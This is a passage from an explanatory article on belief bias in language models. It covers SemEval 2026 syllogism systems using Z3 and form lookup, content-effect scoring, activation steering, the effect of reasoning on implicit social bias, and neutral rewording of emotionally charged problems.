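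This success shows that a sensitive subject doesn't always prevent strong reasoning. It doesn't show whether the subject made the model slightly worse, because there was no neutral problem of equal difficulty for comparison. It is also weak evidence of how the model would perform for ordinary users, whose similar requests might trigger a filter.

No published study appears to have graded the correctness of answers on matched dual-use and neutral tasks. *RefusalBench* has matched tasks, but Weidener and colleagues didn't grade the content of the answers. *BioTIER* records whether a model provided the requested information, not whether the information was right. *BioSecBench-Refusal*'s direct test counts any attempt by an agent as acceptance of the task, even if the answer is wrong.

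Some biology tests grade performance. *ABC-Bench* (2026) scored models and human experts on three practical tasks, and every model outperformed the median expert. It also reported refusals for each task, but the tasks differ in difficulty as well as risk. LatchBio, a company whose researchers worked on *BioSecBench-Refusal*, found that agents analysing pathogens often fail through poor scientific judgement rather than lack of knowledge. Those failures could reflect the difficulty of the science rather than the danger of the subject, because there was no matched neutral task for comparison. LatchBio recommends reporting ability and refusals separately.

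Grading the answers to *RefusalBench*'s matched requests would be a good start, but accuracy could differ for reasons other than the danger of the subject. One of the benign targets is EGFR, a human protein that cancer researchers have studied intensively. A model might give a worse answer about an obscure bacterial protein because its training data contained less about that protein. Researchers would also have to record which model produced each answer. If a system passed the dual-use requests to a weaker model, accuracy would fall on those requests even if neither model reasoned worse about dangerous subjects.

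## What reduces the effect?

The most reliable remedy for belief bias is to have a language model translate a problem into formal logic and use another program to check whether the conclusion follows. Changing a model's internal activity and giving it time to reason have also reduced bias, but neither works on every model. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on subjects such as penguins and apples, so the gains may not carry over to distressing or dangerous ones.

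### Letting another program do the logic

One argument in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* is that some fish are penguins, all penguins belong to the class of birds, and therefore some birds are fish. It is valid but hard to believe. The system should handle it in three steps:

1. A language model identifies the three categories and the type of each sentence ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not").
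2. A program turns the sentences into formulas. The premises become ∃x (Fish(x) ∧ Penguin(x)), meaning that at least one thing is both a fish and a penguin, and ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)), meaning that every penguin is a bird. The conclusion becomes ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Fish(x)).
3. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, receives the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, ¬∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Fish(x)).

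If the first premise is true, something is both a fish and a penguin. By the second premise, it is also a bird. But the last formula is true only if nothing is both a bird and a fish, so the three formulas can't all be true, and the argument is valid. Z3 would give the same result if the categories were A, B and C, so plausibility can't influence this step.

### Results from SemEval

For Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval competition, teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, whether or not they were plausible. At least nine submissions got every answer right on the main English test. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) did so in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* by having Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters, as in "All A are B". A simple program then looked up the argument's form in a table. Syllogisms have only 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid. Fu, He and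 colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score by looking up forms.

Another approach is to train a model on arguments that have no familiar content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real terms with placeholders in the training data. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a small model to translate arguments for a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The results were:

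| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with a table of valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B trained with placeholders | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3 4B with a theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |

SemEval's content effect is the average of two kinds of gap, in percentage points. One is the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, and the other is the gap between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. The score is

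accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

A system with 95 percent accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 95 / (1 + ln 6), or about 34. With no content effect, it would score 95. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gentler penalty, multiplying accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where belief and logic agree and those where they conflict. With 95 percent accuracy and a gap of 5 points, the score is about 90.

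SemEval's penalty exaggerates small differences. The test had 191 arguments, and one system that got four wrong scored 95.8 because its mistakes fell evenly across the four combinations of validity and plausibility. Two systems that each got one wrong scored 57.7. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased model with 98 percent accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, which would cut its score by more than half. Only four submissions to the main English test had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

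The measure also counts errors unrelated to belief. A system that called every argument invalid would have a content effect of 50, even though plausibility didn't affect its answers.

### When the translation is wrong

The benefit comes from the prover rather than from the formulas. In a separate test on 500 arguments, Kartáč and colleagues' system was 95.8 percent accurate, with a content effect of 2.3. When the language model judged the formulas in place of the prover, accuracy fell to 79.2 percent and the content effect rose to 20.2. The model did better when it judged the original sentences (84.2 percent and 14.7).

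Translation can fail on ordinary phrasing. In the penguin argument, the model that prepared the formulas for Z3 treated "class of birds" and "birds" as different categories. Nothing connected penguins with birds, so Z3 rejected the argument, which was correct given the formulas it received. Such mistakes mostly affect valid arguments, because one missing connection is enough to make a valid argument invalid, while an invalid argument usually remains invalid. Z3 alone judged 98 percent of the invalid arguments correctly, but only 52 percent of the valid ones.

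FregeLogic has five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument, and uses Z3 only when the vote is three to two. This raised accuracy from 93.4 to 94.3 percent. Z3 overturned the majority 30 times and was wrong 11 times, always by rejecting a valid argument. Eight of those 11 arguments had unbelievable content. Absurd premises do not seem to be harder to translate, though, because when Z3 judged every argument, it did slightly better on unbelievable valid arguments (53.9 percent) than on believable ones (50.5 percent).

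A model that translates premises into formal logic could still be swayed by content if it silently corrected an absurd premise, such as by writing that no fish are penguins. It might also soften an offensive premise or decline to translate it. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) restricted models to reasoning steps that a theorem-proving program had certified. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee that the model reads the original sentences correctly. In their tests, a bad translation usually left the model unable to reach a conclusion. Models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 percent of solutions, mostly after missing a "not".

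Some apparent bias comes from the answer key. Gemini accepted the argument that because no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, some vehicles are bikes. Muhamad and colleagues attribute this to the conclusion being plausible. However, the competition assumed that every category has members, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues describe another argument of this form as logically valid but not a proper syllogism. They also found that wrong answers in the key accounted for 10 of their system's 21 errors on the 500 arguments.

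FregeLogic needs six calls to language models for each argument. The calls take about 12 seconds one after another, or 3 seconds if the voting models run at the same time, while Z3 takes less than a hundredth of a second. A bigger limitation is that the whole problem must be translated into formal terms. This is possible for a grade calculation, but usually not for a judgement about whether a patient's symptoms suggest poisoning.

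### Changing a model's internal activity

Valentino and colleagues tried to correct the bias inside the model, using a method known as activation steering. They had a model judge 2,400 syllogisms and found a direction in one of its later layers, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity. But they subtracted the average activity for the model's wrong answers from the average for its correct ones. When the model judged a new argument, they added a multiple of this direction, Δ, to its activity:

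new activity = old activity + αΔ.

They tried values of α between −3 and 3 and reported the best one for each model, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on fresh arguments. These are the results for six of the eight models, with the content effect measured as in SemEval:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
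| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no value of α was better than leaving the model unchanged. Oddly, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B did best with a negative α, which pushes the activity away from the average for correct answers. This is probably because the direction mainly controls how likely a model is to answer "valid". Negative values generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive values improved it on invalid ones. A fixed push can therefore help a model that gives one answer too often, but in other models, losses on one kind of argument may cancel out gains on the other.

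For the two models that didn't improve, Valentino and colleagues chose the direction of the push separately for each argument. A program found the stored examples most similar to the model's activity and pushed the model towards "valid" or "invalid", whichever label most of those examples had. Llama's accuracy rose to 92.6 percent and its content effect fell to 4.0. Qwen's accuracy didn't change, but its content effect fell to 5.2.

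This second method in effect adds a separate validity classifier, trained on labelled arguments that probably had the same logical forms as the test, so it may not help with unfamiliar kinds of argument. But the result suggests that Llama's activity contained information about validity that its answers didn't reflect.

Steering can also harm other abilities. On two other logic tests, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent and from 92.0 to 85.6 percent. Basu and colleagues' safety steering also had mixed results on arithmetic problems with harmful storylines. Both methods require access to a model's internal activity, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

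### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly reduced models' belief bias on Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms, but longer reasoning doesn't weaken every learned association. Apsel and Jones tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026), using 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one test, a model received a shuffled list of words about careers and families and had to write a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each word.

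The bias score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. If each share is five out of seven, the score is 0.43. A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. The average scores were:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
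| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI result compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The small change for Gemini was not statistically significant.

Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near unpleasant words such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations. Perhaps reasoning helps some models recognise a social stereotype and apply what they learned about stereotypes in training. That would fit the finding that reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt and almost none on those involving skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

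The word test has no correct answers, so it measures changes in judgement rather than mistakes. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct questions. Tak and colleagues similarly found that reasoning made models' choices more responsive to induced emotion.

The way a prompt asks for reasoning may matter as well. When FregeLogic's developers added step-by-step reasoning to the worked examples in a prompt, the content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 in Llama 4 Maverick but fell from 11.4 to 5.2 in Qwen3 32B. They used only 200 arguments. On a test that size, an unbiased model with 88 percent accuracy would show a content effect of about 5 by Kartáč and colleagues' formula, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

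### Rewriting the question in neutral words

In Dokme and colleagues' tests, rewording the problems neutrally recovered most of the accuracy that smaller models had lost, but telling models to ignore the emotion didn't work. Rewording is safe when the correct answer depends only on facts that the new version keeps, which in the grade problem are the marks, their weights and the pass mark.

Even a calm rewrite can lose a distinction that matters to the argument. One SemEval argument was that not every dog is a poodle, every dog is a canine, and so some canines are not poodles. The French version used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", which turned the second premise into "every dog is a dog". Muhamad and colleagues' program then rejected the argument, although it was valid.

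The emotion may also be relevant information. Suppose someone writes that they can't bear the pain any longer and asks how many paracetamol tablets they can take. A neutral version of the question, "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?", has a standard answer. A good reply to the original would also ask how many tablets they have already taken and whether they are thinking of harming themselves.

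Rewriting can hide intent in the same way. A person who complains about a neighbour's barking dog and then asks which plants are poisonous to dogs may be planning to hurt it. Without the complaint, the question could come from a careful dog owner. In cases like these, a model should respond differently to the two versions. One solution is to use a neutral version for any calculation and the original message to decide how to respond.

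In dual-use work, replacing a pathogen's name with a letter could remove both biological facts that affect the answer and the warning sign that a safety filter relies on. Verified access is the better option for scientists whose legitimate work a filter blocks.

### Checks a user can make

Someone who suspects that a subject is affecting a model's answers can test this directly:

1. Write a neutral version of the problem, and check that every number, condition, "not" and "only" has survived and that the question is the same.
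2. Put each version in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other, and repeat both several times because answers vary.
3. Compare the final answers and the steps. If a problem has one correct answer and the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but it isn't necessarily the charged one. If they agree, both may still be wrong, so check important results with a calculator or an expert.
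4. Record correct answers, wrong answers, partial answers and refusals separately, and note which model replied if the system can switch between models.

An organisation with many test problems can count the pairs in which the model answered both versions but got only one right. If the subject makes no difference, the charged version should be the wrong one in about half of these pairs. With ten such pairs, a split of eight to two or more uneven would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time, and a split of nine to one or more uneven about 2 percent.
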